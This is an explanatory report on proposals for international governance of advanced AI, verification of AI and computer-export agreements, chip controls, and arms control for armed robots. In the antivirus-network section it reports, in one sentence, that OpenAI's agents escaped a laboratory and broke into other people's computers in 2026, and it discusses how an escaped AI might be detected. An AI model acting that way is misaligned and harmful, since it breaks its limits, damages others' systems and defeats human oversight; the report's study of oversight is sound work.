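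If openness is a precondition, the scheme would work worst in the closed countries where Hughes thought the main dangers lay. Relying on outsiders to raise the alarm is also hard to reconcile with review before publication, which withholds information from them. Hughes accepted that there would be trade-offs between safety and freedom. Perhaps reviewers could remove technical details but still disclose that a project exists, which is most of what a campaigner needs.

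All this had to be in place before a disaster. Hughes cited safer cars and chemicals as proof that public pressure can produce regulation, but acknowledged that those campaigns could draw on past accidents, unlike a campaign for AI regulation. Even the IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima. He hoped for a global movement strong enough to force companies and governments to act, and noted that the Soviet Union had collapsed when almost nobody expected it. The Soviet collapse shows that politics can change suddenly, but not necessarily in the direction he wanted.

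### Experts, voters and engineers

The judge Richard Posner gave more authority to experts. The publisher's abstract of his book *Catastrophe* (Posner, 2004) includes AI among the dangers he discusses, and he imagined robots that might put people in zoos or enslave them. But *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) lists four risks that Posner's book examines closely, and they do not include AI. They are asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism.

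His proposals include a science court, a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophes, an international environmental protection agency and an agency for biological weapons (Quirk, 2006). A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) adds that the science court would examine dangerous government research, and that the environmental agency would enforce a modified Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, under the United Nations. The libertarian Mises Daily matches a remedy to each of the four main dangers, and none of the remedies is for AI.

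A reviewer quoted on Marginal Revolution called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and thought that only political negotiation could settle disagreements about risk. This is a serious objection for AI, because experts disagreed about it. At a science court in 2004, most AI researchers would probably have testified that there was nothing to worry about. Posner also differed from Hughes on openness. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he was willing to restrict what foreign students could study.

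Bill Hibbard trusted voters instead, arguing in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) and later writings that elected governments should regulate powerful AI. Otherwise, he warned, a machine's values would reflect the aims of whoever paid for it, such as a company seeking profit or an army seeking to win wars. He criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. His plan would begin with a public movement in democracies and extend to other countries through the weapons treaties he suggested in 2006. Its weakness, like that of Hughes's plan, was that voters in one country cannot put pressure on an authoritarian rival.

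Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, expected desktop factories that could build a wide range of products, including weapons, out of molecules. They favoured a single development programme under international administration, followed by widespread but restricted use of the factories. Hughes adopted their idea of sealing the factory's software in an encrypted "black box" that would block the manufacture of dangerous products, with only vetted engineers able to see the source code.

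A single programme would remove the race that Shulman and Armstrong feared, but it would also concentrate power, and states would have to agree on who ran it. Phoenix and Treder designed their plan for nanotechnology rather than AI. The part most relevant to AI is the built-in lock, because a company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests in much the same way, until somebody steals or publishes the model.

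The legal scholars Kenneth Abbott, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester proposed a framework convention on nanotechnology, the most modest of the plans and perhaps the most practical. Such a treaty begins with general aims, regular meetings and shared information, and members add binding protocols later, when they know more. The precedent was the ozone layer convention, which states signed in 1985 without promising any particular cuts in harmful chemicals. They agreed on cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

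A framework convention suits a technology whose dangers are still uncertain, and it would have suited AI in 2007 better than a regulator with military powers. But the 1992 climate convention was also a framework convention, and emissions kept rising for decades. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer at a reasonable cost, while fossil fuels were much harder to give up. Advanced AI probably resembles fossil fuels in this respect. The approach also takes time, and an intelligence explosion might not allow two years between a first treaty and a second.

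The Millennium Project, an international network for futures research, had studied global challenges since the 1990s, but its detailed plans for governing AI came later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, written for the network soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Glenn compared seven governance models, including an agency like the IAEA, and called for licences and continuous audits. He thought the IAEA model was easy to understand but probably too static for machines that rewrite themselves.

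Joy, Hughes and Hibbard explicitly included AI in their proposals. Posner discussed the danger of AI but proposed no institution for it, and the two nanotechnology plans did not cover AI.

| Proposal | Covers AI? | Scope | Powers | Members | Funding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment, 2000 | Yes, under robotics | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics | Limits on research | Everyone | No plan | Inspections, ethical codes, whistleblowers |
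| Environmental and bioweapons agencies, 2004 | No | Climate, germ weapons | Enforcing a revised climate treaty; control of germ weapons | States | No detailed plan | Strongest for the climate treaty |
| Democratic regulation of AI, 2002–2006 | Yes | Powerful AI, including weapons | Regulation of machines; weapons treaties | Democracies first, then treaty members | No detailed plan | National law |
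| International nanotechnology administration, 2003 | No | Molecular factories | One development programme; restricted use | States jointly | No detailed plan | Locks built into the factories |
| Global technology regulation, 2007 | Yes | Genetics, nanotechnology, AI | Inspection, safety standards, review of research | All states | Public money and a tax on firms | Economic sanctions, then force |
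| Framework convention, 2006–2008 | No | Nanotechnology | Meetings, shared information, later protocols | States that choose to join | Probably members' contributions | None until members add it |

### The bodies of 2025 and 2026

The international bodies that dealt with advanced AI in late 2026 had much weaker powers than Hughes wanted. There is no known evidence that the proposals of 2000 to 2009 led to those bodies.

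The UN General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others to discuss the subject, and the Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military AI, so they leave out much of what Joy, Hughes and Hibbard feared.

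The panel most resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Glenn had rejected that model as insufficient because it had not produced a system for governing the climate. Such a panel could still be useful, because AI researchers and policy scholars in 2007 disagreed about basic facts, and a treaty is hard to negotiate when governments do not share a view of the danger. The panel could report that a risk was growing, but it could not make anyone reduce it.

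The network of national AI institutes has more technical ability. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members jointly develop tests for AI systems and compare results, and each pays for its own institute. Some of this work is what Hughes meant by common safety standards. But the network has no right to inspect a company or penalise a state, and China was not among its founders.

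China takes part in the AI dialogue that the United States announced on 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November. The talks need agreement from only two countries, which had most of the leading developers. They are also the least formal of the arrangements, with no treaty, inspectors or penalties, and either government can stop attending.

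All of this is close to what Thierer (2023), one of the main critics of a global regulator, recommended in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He argued that such a regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He preferred constant communication, informal rules and cooperation between professional bodies. He also wanted the United States to match the technical abilities of its adversaries.

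Thierer was right, at least up to 2026, that governments would choose talks over a regulator, but talks may not be enough. A hotline can help after an accident that people survive, and it might prevent a war that would start from a misunderstanding. However, it doesn't change the incentives of two governments that both expect to gain by taking fewer precautions.

If governments later decide they need something stronger, it will take time to build. Glenn estimated that it could take ten, twenty or more years to write and ratify a treaty on artificial general intelligence and set up a system to enforce it. On that estimate, work that began in 2007, when Hughes published his proposal, would have finished in 2017 at the earliest and might still have been under way in 2027.

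## Could an agreement on computers and software have been checked?

An agency like the one Hughes wanted would need inspectors and something for them to look for. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are rare and give off radiation. But an AI program of 2007 could run on the same machines as a payroll system, and its owners could copy it to another country in minutes. So even people who favoured an agreement doubted that anyone could verify that the parties were keeping it.

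### The pessimistic case

Shulman and Armstrong expected an AI agreement to be much harder to check than a nuclear one. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment that outsiders can recognise. AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, and any rich country has both in its universities, banks and film studios. Inspectors would therefore need "incredibly intrusive" access to scientists and computers throughout every member state.

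Punishment would be harder too. If a country secretly builds a bomb, others can still impose sanctions afterwards. A country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. Their chances would depend on how long the work took. If they had a 10 per cent chance of spotting a hidden project in any given month, they would catch a two-year project 92 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 27 per cent.

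Governments would also need a strong reason to accept such monitoring. AI was already useful, and Shulman and Armstrong thought it would be politically very difficult to give up large, steady gains to avoid a distant and unpredictable danger. But they thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since countries can at least deter a new nuclear power or rely on an ally that can.

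A large project may be harder to hide than this argument implies. People able to lead AI research are much scarcer than computers, and their colleagues notice when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Hughes suggested monitoring scientific publications worldwide to identify dangerous lines of research and the people pursuing them. Such monitoring might reveal that a project existed, though probably not where it was or how far it had got.

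Hughes supported inspection but acknowledged its limits. He wrote that monitoring systems "can inevitably be deceived", and that even inspections at any time and place were losing their value because laboratories were shrinking. A dangerous biology laboratory was already far easier to hide than a bomb factory. He thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI, so surveillance would have to spread through the world's computer networks.

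### What could an antivirus network detect?

Hughes took as his model the loose network of companies and public bodies that fight computer viruses. He wanted it to work with law enforcement and cyberwarfare agencies, and to watch for "self-willed information architectures" as well as viruses. He compared this to the World Health Organization's network for spotting epidemics, and to a proposal for satellites that would detect heat from runaway nanomachines.

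Antivirus companies in 2007 mostly compared files with fragments of known malicious programs. That method requires a specimen, and nobody had one of a self-willed AI. The companies also looked for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying itself into other files or contacting thousands of unfamiliar machines. This could have caught an AI spreading across the internet. Hughes had that case in mind because he thought a mind might emerge there without a designer. It might also catch an AI that escaped from a laboratory and broke into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

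The network would have been of little use against a deliberate project. A laboratory that runs an AI on its own machines infects nobody, so there are no victims to complain. A government could also keep those machines off the internet. Even if an AI escaped, the network would detect it only after it had begun to spread, which could be too late if Shulman and Armstrong were right about the speed of an intelligence explosion.

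False alarms would have been another problem. People were using about a billion personal computers by 2008, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in a million of them each day would have produced a thousand false alarms a day. Analysts could take a suspected virus apart and see what it did, but they had no comparable test for whether a program had a will of its own.

Stuxnet, an early case of secret state software, shows both the value and the limits of such a network. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and had been circulating for about a year when a small antivirus company in Belarus identified it in June 2010. The company could find it only because it had spread to computers outside the plant.

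Hughes's chapter also described an idea that has held up better, the biologist George Church's proposal to control the machines that make DNA. Manufacturers would fit them with electronic locators, program them to refuse dangerous sequences, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Hughes did not suggest the same for computers. Such controls would have made little sense in 2007, because AI researchers used much the same computers as everyone else.

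### Lie detectors and machine inspectors

Bostrom suggested that better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, could help a world authority stay in control. Lie detection could also allow inspectors to question researchers instead of searching every computer.

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, 50 of whom work on a forbidden project. Inspectors question 500 researchers chosen at random, using a lie detector that catches 90 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. They would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 50. They would also flag about 25 innocent people, so they would need other evidence before accusing the government.

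That is a good result for so few interviews, but it relies on a device that nobody had. It also assumes that the government puts the 50 on the list. Even they could pass by answering honestly if they did not know what they were working on, as was true of most of the workers who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Caplan's warning applies here too, because a government could use the same detector to find its critics.

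Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI systems might make the problem easier. If the first advanced systems caused no catastrophe but gave some countries a decisive advantage, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules, and the world could "go slow" on the later steps. But enforcement would begin only after somebody had won the first and perhaps most dangerous part of the race. The losers would also have to trust the winners to follow the rules themselves.

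A more modest version would not need a winner. Inspectors from every side might use AI systems that could read millions of records but were too weak to seize power. Omohundro's "provably limited" monitoring would allow these systems to report a violation and do nothing else. Each government would still want proof that no rival had tampered with the systems, so the problem of verification would remain, though there would be less to verify.

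### Export rules on fast computers

Before 2010, governments already controlled exports of one ingredient of AI, supercomputers, though for other reasons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 40 member states in 2006, coordinates export rules for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on lists of goods and exchange information about sales to outsiders, but each applies the lists through its own laws. Members did not agree to limit what they built or how many supercomputers they owned.

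The United States wanted to keep the fastest computers from countries that might use them to design weapons, while allowing its companies to sell the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes these export controls in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to "tier 3" countries, such as China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. They could sell almost none to Iran, North Korea or Syria.

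Export controls included some verification. A buyer in a tier 3 country had to sign a plan for keeping a licensed machine secure, and exporters had to file reports for checks after delivery. But GAO found in 2002 that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers used many of the computers it exported to places such as China. If an exporting country could not keep track of large machines that it had sold and recorded itself, inspectors would surely have struggled to track machines that a government had built in secret.

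The limits kept rising because ordinary computers were getting faster. Regulators measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, announced an increase in the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified a later increase on the grounds that machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS were widely available, which made that level "realistic and enforceable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records a further rise to 190,000 MTOPS.

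| Year of change | Old level | New level | What the level governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 195 MTOPS | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 2001 | 12,500 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | Advance notice of sales to tier 3 |
| 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for sales to tier 3 |
| 2006 | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Licences for sales to tier 3, under a new formula |

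### The formula of 2006

The old formula was called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). The exporter took the speed of each processing element and multiplied it by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length in bits of the numbers the element worked on. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full, and arithmetic on 32-bit numbers counted for two-thirds. The exporter then added up these adjusted speeds, counting the fastest element in full and the others at 75 per cent if they shared memory. Without shared memory, the discount grew with the number of elements, and slow connections increased it further.

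The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) why it was abandoning CTP. CTP was difficult to calculate, and because it included arithmetic on short numbers, it could overstate the scientific ability of cheap processors by a factor of two. It also undervalued vector processors, which can apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were especially useful for national security work. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), also from the bureau, adds that some CTP calculations required secret details of a computer's design, and that experts could still disagree about the answer.

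The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar members agreed to it in December 2005, and the US rule took effect on 24 April 2006. An exporter calculates APP in three steps:

1. For each processor, find the largest number of additions and multiplications it can do in one cycle, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more.
2. Multiply this by the number of cycles per second to get the processor's rate, R.
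3. Multiply each rate by a weight, W, and add the results: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly reflects how well each kind performed on the applications the government cared about. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. A computer above 0.75 WT needed an export licence for tier 3.

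A computer with 1,000 non-vector processors, each able to do 10 billion operations per second (10 gigaflops), could do 10 trillion operations per second in total (10 teraflops). Multiplying this by 0.3 gives 3.0 WT, four times the limit. A machine with 250 of these processors would be exactly at the limit.

This calculation holds only if the exporter has to add the processors together. The rule required this for processors that shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware, but not for computers on an ordinary local network. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the rule to mean that a cluster using a standard network such as Ethernet scores the same as its fastest single computer, however many computers it contains. If the 1,000 processors were in 1,000 separate computers on an Ethernet network, the cluster would score 0.003 WT, or 1/250 of the limit.

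The guide's examples show how much this mattered. The first row below applies the guide's figures for one four-processor computer to a cluster of 256.

| Machine | Processors | Peak speed, teraflops | APP, WT | Share of the 0.75 WT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cluster of 256 ordinary servers | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.006 | 0.8% |
| Cray XT3, with its own fast network | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 213% |
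| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | about 18 | 16.6 | about 2,200% |

The first two machines have the same number of processors running at the same speed, but their scores differ by a factor of 256. Part of the gap reflects a real difference, because processors with a fast network can work closely together on one problem, such as simulating an explosion, whereas an Ethernet cluster does best on work that splits into separate pieces. The rest is a concession to the fact that no government could stop people from buying ordinary servers and cables.

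APP would also have been a poor measure for an AI treaty. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, and in 2006 that included the graphics chips in home computers. AI researchers soon found that such chips were very good at training neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and usually work well with shorter numbers. CTP, the formula that regulators had dropped, gave some credit for arithmetic on shorter numbers, so it was better suited to AI in this respect.

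### Clusters and cheap processors

Before the formula changed, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines. A country that could not buy one fast computer could exceed the limit by linking many slower ones, none of which needed a licence. This is a serious problem for any agreement that limits the size of a single computer, and it would apply to AI as much as to weapons design.

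However, clusters were an imperfect substitute. When the government raised the limit in 2002, GAO objected that the change would give countries of concern computers they had found difficult to build themselves. The government had also expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available, but IT World Canada reported GAO's finding that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a machine. The controls probably delayed some buyers but could not stop them.

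In 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security set the new export limit for computers at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), partly because China already had clusters of ordinary processors on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The bureau argued that the government should concentrate on expensive, specially designed machines, which it could still control.

GAO was not convinced by the evidence for the figure of 0.75 WT. Officials had relied on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers, and had not recorded how they derived the figure from their data. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they had compared information from industry, universities and intelligence sources, and that computers become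 obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a machine the United States no longer finds useful may still have military uses elsewhere.

Both sides had a point, but the disagreement would have been worse under a treaty. In this case, officials of one government, with access to the same files, could not agree whether a limit had a sound basis. Rival governments would have had to agree on a limit and then revise it every few years. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members decided to raise the limit again, and according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the US president's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011.

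### What large data centres have changed

The AI industry of the 2020s looks very different from the one that Hughes and Shulman described. Companies train their most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can be seen from space and can use as much electricity as a city. Nearly all the most advanced chips are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Frontier AI therefore needs rare and recognisable inputs, including the kind of "facility" that Hughes dismissed.

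*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) asked whether inspectors could take advantage of this. It examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. An earlier system against the spread of weapons focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the inspectors stronger powers.

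Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than the ones governments had managed with nuclear weapons. Companies might fear that inspectors would steal their secrets, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He recommended developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. He also wanted governments to start early with a limited system they could expand, because each of the strongest nuclear systems had grown out of a weaker one.

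The nuclear record is less comforting than it sounds, partly because it would not include a violation that nobody discovered. Governments also accepted inspections after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them, and Baker recognised that they gave AI a lower priority. Even a system that works can end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had one of the verification systems that Baker praised, but the treaty expired in February 2026.

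#### How inspectors could check chips

Baker relied on a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched it. Inspectors would also need a register of who owned which chips, starting at the factory.

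Sampling would reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If those 1,000 chips were missing from the register, however, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing. The register is therefore the most important part of the system, and the small number of factories is the best reason to think that inspectors could keep one.

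The draft agreement that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2025 uses a similar approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the amount of computing in a training run, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. It would also forbid some AI research, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to keep that ability out of reach. Export limits on computers had only ever needed to be raised, which is much easier for industry to accept.

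A ban on research also brings back the problem that Shulman and Armstrong described. To enforce it, inspectors would have to watch which ideas scientists were working on, which they don't need to do to count chips.

#### The critics

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control is not ready for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on each side can confirm. Under one treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a similar instrument that can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

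Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, and their objection is strongest against rules on what a system may do. A limit on computing avoids part of that objection because people can measure chips and electricity. But it is a cruder rule, since it would stop a large model even if it were harmless and allow a small one even if it were dangerous.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that meaningful verification against a hostile government is almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They also expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese leadership would let its own companies cheat. If they are right about China, an unverified treaty would put the United States at a disadvantage,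 but that is as much an argument for better inspections as for having no treaty.

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to chips over the internet. This would need no cooperation from rivals. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs might last five to ten years.

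### Chip export controls

The United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rule scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so it covers the short-number arithmetic that APP ignored. The first version applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, sold versions with slower connections until the government dropped that condition a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips with these slower connections. As with the Ethernet clusters of 2006, buyers could still get the computing power they wanted under a rule that depended on connections.

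The United States loosened its chip export policy in 2025. The Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect. The rule would have extended chip controls to much of the world. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip well above the 2022 limit, to approved customers in China.

Enforcement has been patchy as well. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing hardware. They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article and that they edited it, so the details are worth checking against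 the references it gives.

The leaks are a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's argument. They reject a treaty because nobody could keep track of what matters, but their own policy fails unless the United States can keep track of chips after selling them. Solving this problem for export control would also solve much of it for a treaty. In May 2025 US senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Church wanted something similar for DNA machines twenty years earlier.

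An export rule still requires less than a treaty would. The rule is meant to keep chips out of some countries. A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States and its allies, and those governments would have to admit foreign inspectors. China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection, and Western export rules give it a reason to build more of them.

Even with a complete register of chips, inspectors would have little chance of finding a stolen copy of a model. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, but the finished model is a file that can run on far fewer chips. Inspectors might still prevent a country from training a more powerful model, but for stolen copies, Hughes was right that there is no facility to inspect.

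## What international rules were proposed for armed robots?

Armed robots were easier to write rules about than superintelligence, because armies already had them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots and only a handful of drones. By April 2009 it had about 7,000 drones, more than double its number of crewed aircraft, and over 12,000 ground robots in Iraq alone, according to the political scientist P. W. Singer in Common Dreams (2009). Most of these machines only watched the enemy or cleared bombs. But Predator drones, which can carry missiles, flew 138,404 combat hours in 2008, 94 per cent more than the year before.

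A person still decided on each drone strike, often from a base in Nevada, but American planners were discussing machines that would choose targets themselves. The critics therefore wanted rules for both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. Shulman and Armstrong thought drones would affect the balance of power much less than an intelligence explosion would, but drones already existed, so diplomats could see what they were being asked to limit.

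### Sparrow's case for arms control

*Predators or Plowshares* (Sparrow, 2009) called for a treaty on military robots, while most other critics called only for more ethical debate. Sparrow accepted that robots keep soldiers out of danger and that better surveillance can help them choose targets, but he worried about the coordination problem that arises when every country pursues these advantages without restraint.

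He did not think killing from a distance was enough to justify arms control, since people already tolerate bombing from a B-52 and shelling from a battleship miles offshore. His main concern was that robots make war more likely. A government that expects few casualties among its own troops may be quicker to fight. Drones can also wait just outside another country's airspace for long periods because their operators work in shifts. A drone flying at 800 kilometres an hour from 100 kilometres away would arrive in seven and a half minutes, leaving the other country little time to find out whether an attack is real.

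Sparrow expected armed robots to become autonomous despite what military spokesmen promised. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can fight without the link has an advantage. Computers may also react so much faster than people that a country at war must use autonomous weapons or fight at a severe disadvantage. A machine's decision to fire could then start a war by accident.

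He suggested starting by limiting how far armed robots can travel and how long their missions can last. If states refused, they could instead keep armed robots a certain distance from other countries in peacetime. From 1,000 kilometres away, the drone in the example would need 75 minutes to arrive. At the very least, he wanted to limit the destructive power of the weapons that long-range robots carry. More controversially, he wanted states to resist developing autonomous weapons at all, which would mean regulating research.

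Sparrow acknowledged that compliance with a treaty on armed robots would be hard to check. Two robots with the same engines, sensors and weapons can have very different abilities if their software differs. Engineers can develop that software in a simulator and install it later as an update, so inspectors might never see a test. Universities also do relevant work, such as teaching robots to play football, for peaceful reasons. He suggested that a treaty might forbid only the combination of AI with weapons, and noted that the chemical and biological weapons treaties partly deal with a similar problem.

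Sparrow's other limits look more practical. Inspectors can measure fuel tanks and bomb racks, and a country's own radar can often detect a large drone near its border. However, Sparrow recognised that armed forces wanted drones largely for their range and endurance. They therefore had a strong reason to refuse the limits that were easiest to check.

He did not expect the United States to negotiate while it was so far ahead, but thought others might catch up within two or three decades by using commercial parts. They caught up sooner. By the mid-2020s Russia and Ukraine were each building huge numbers of cheap drones. The United States still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, so losing a lead evidently does not always make a country want arms control.

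### Altmann, Sharkey and the founding of ICRAC

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, wanted states to limit weapons before they deployed them, an approach called preventive arms control. States would first assess whether a new weapon would undermine existing treaties and the laws of war, make a crisis less stable, or endanger people and the environment in peacetime. If so, they could restrict it during research, development or testing. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Altmann recalled that he came to the subject through his work on microsystems and nanotechnology, in which one of his main recommendations was to limit uncrewed vehicles of every size. He wrote a chapter on preventive arms control for such vehicles in 2009, listed in the bibliography of CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*. In a 2010 talk, reported in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military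 nanotechnology* (2010), he warned that other states would probably follow if the American programme succeeded.

Altmann proposed specific limits in a later article, whose abstract is on the website of ICRAC, the robot arms control committee he helped to found. He wanted to ban attacks made without a human decision in each case, and to ban small and very small armed vehicles. If states would not ban larger armed drones, he wanted to cap their numbers, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did for tanks and combat aircraft. Under that treaty, states exchanged lists of their equipment and inspectors visited bases to count it.

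Inspectors can check a limit on vehicles the size of a tank by counting them, but an army can hide thousands of small drones in a warehouse. A ban on small armed drones is no easier to check, because a hobbyist's drone can carry a grenade. Liran Antebi, an Israeli security researcher, argues that military limits on robots will not work unless governments also restrict civilian use. In 2023, Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set numerical limits on weapons, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation.

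Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that states keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, so that human control could be checked. States would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, and investigators could ask to see the record if an attack looked suspicious. The records would show how a state had used a weapon, but not what the weapon could do. A state could keep its operators in charge in peacetime and switch to autonomous attack in a war, when it would be least willing to hand over records.

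Noel Sharkey did the most to bring the issue to public attention. In a 2007 *Guardian* article, he called for international legislation and a code of ethics for autonomous robots at war, but he proposed no inspection scheme. The REF case study *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that he spoke to senior officers in 26 countries, and that four of those countries used his findings in officer training. British universities write these case studies to show the influence of their research, so this one probably describes his influence in the most favourable terms.

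In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), Sharkey, Altmann, Sparrow and Asaro asked governments to begin discussing arms control for military robots urgently. The discussion was to cover:

- the danger that robots would lower the threshold for war;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems;
- limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
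- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems;
- a ban on robot weapons in space.

The founders did not say how anyone would verify these rules. A larger group, meeting in Berlin in October 2010, also called for limits on the number, endurance and minimum size of armed robots. Its statement required that at least one person be legally accountable for every decision to use force. The signatories called this principle "verifiable and enforceable", but did not explain how to verify it. They allowed exceptions for automation that was already customary and for machines that protect people from immediate threats, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. With different software, some of those guns could also fire at crewed aircraft. Some participants did not endorse the statement, and the disagreements were about ethics as well as wording.

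### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

In a 2007 report for the US Army and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and it can hold its fire when in danger because its survival matters less than a soldier's. Arkin thought the critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier rather than with real ones. He cited an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

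Arkin designed a program called an "ethical governor" to keep robots within the law. Before a robot fires, the governor checks the proposed attack against the robot's orders and the laws of war. It allows the attack only if an order requires it and no rule forbids it. The robot then looks for a weapon and an aim that would harm civilians less.

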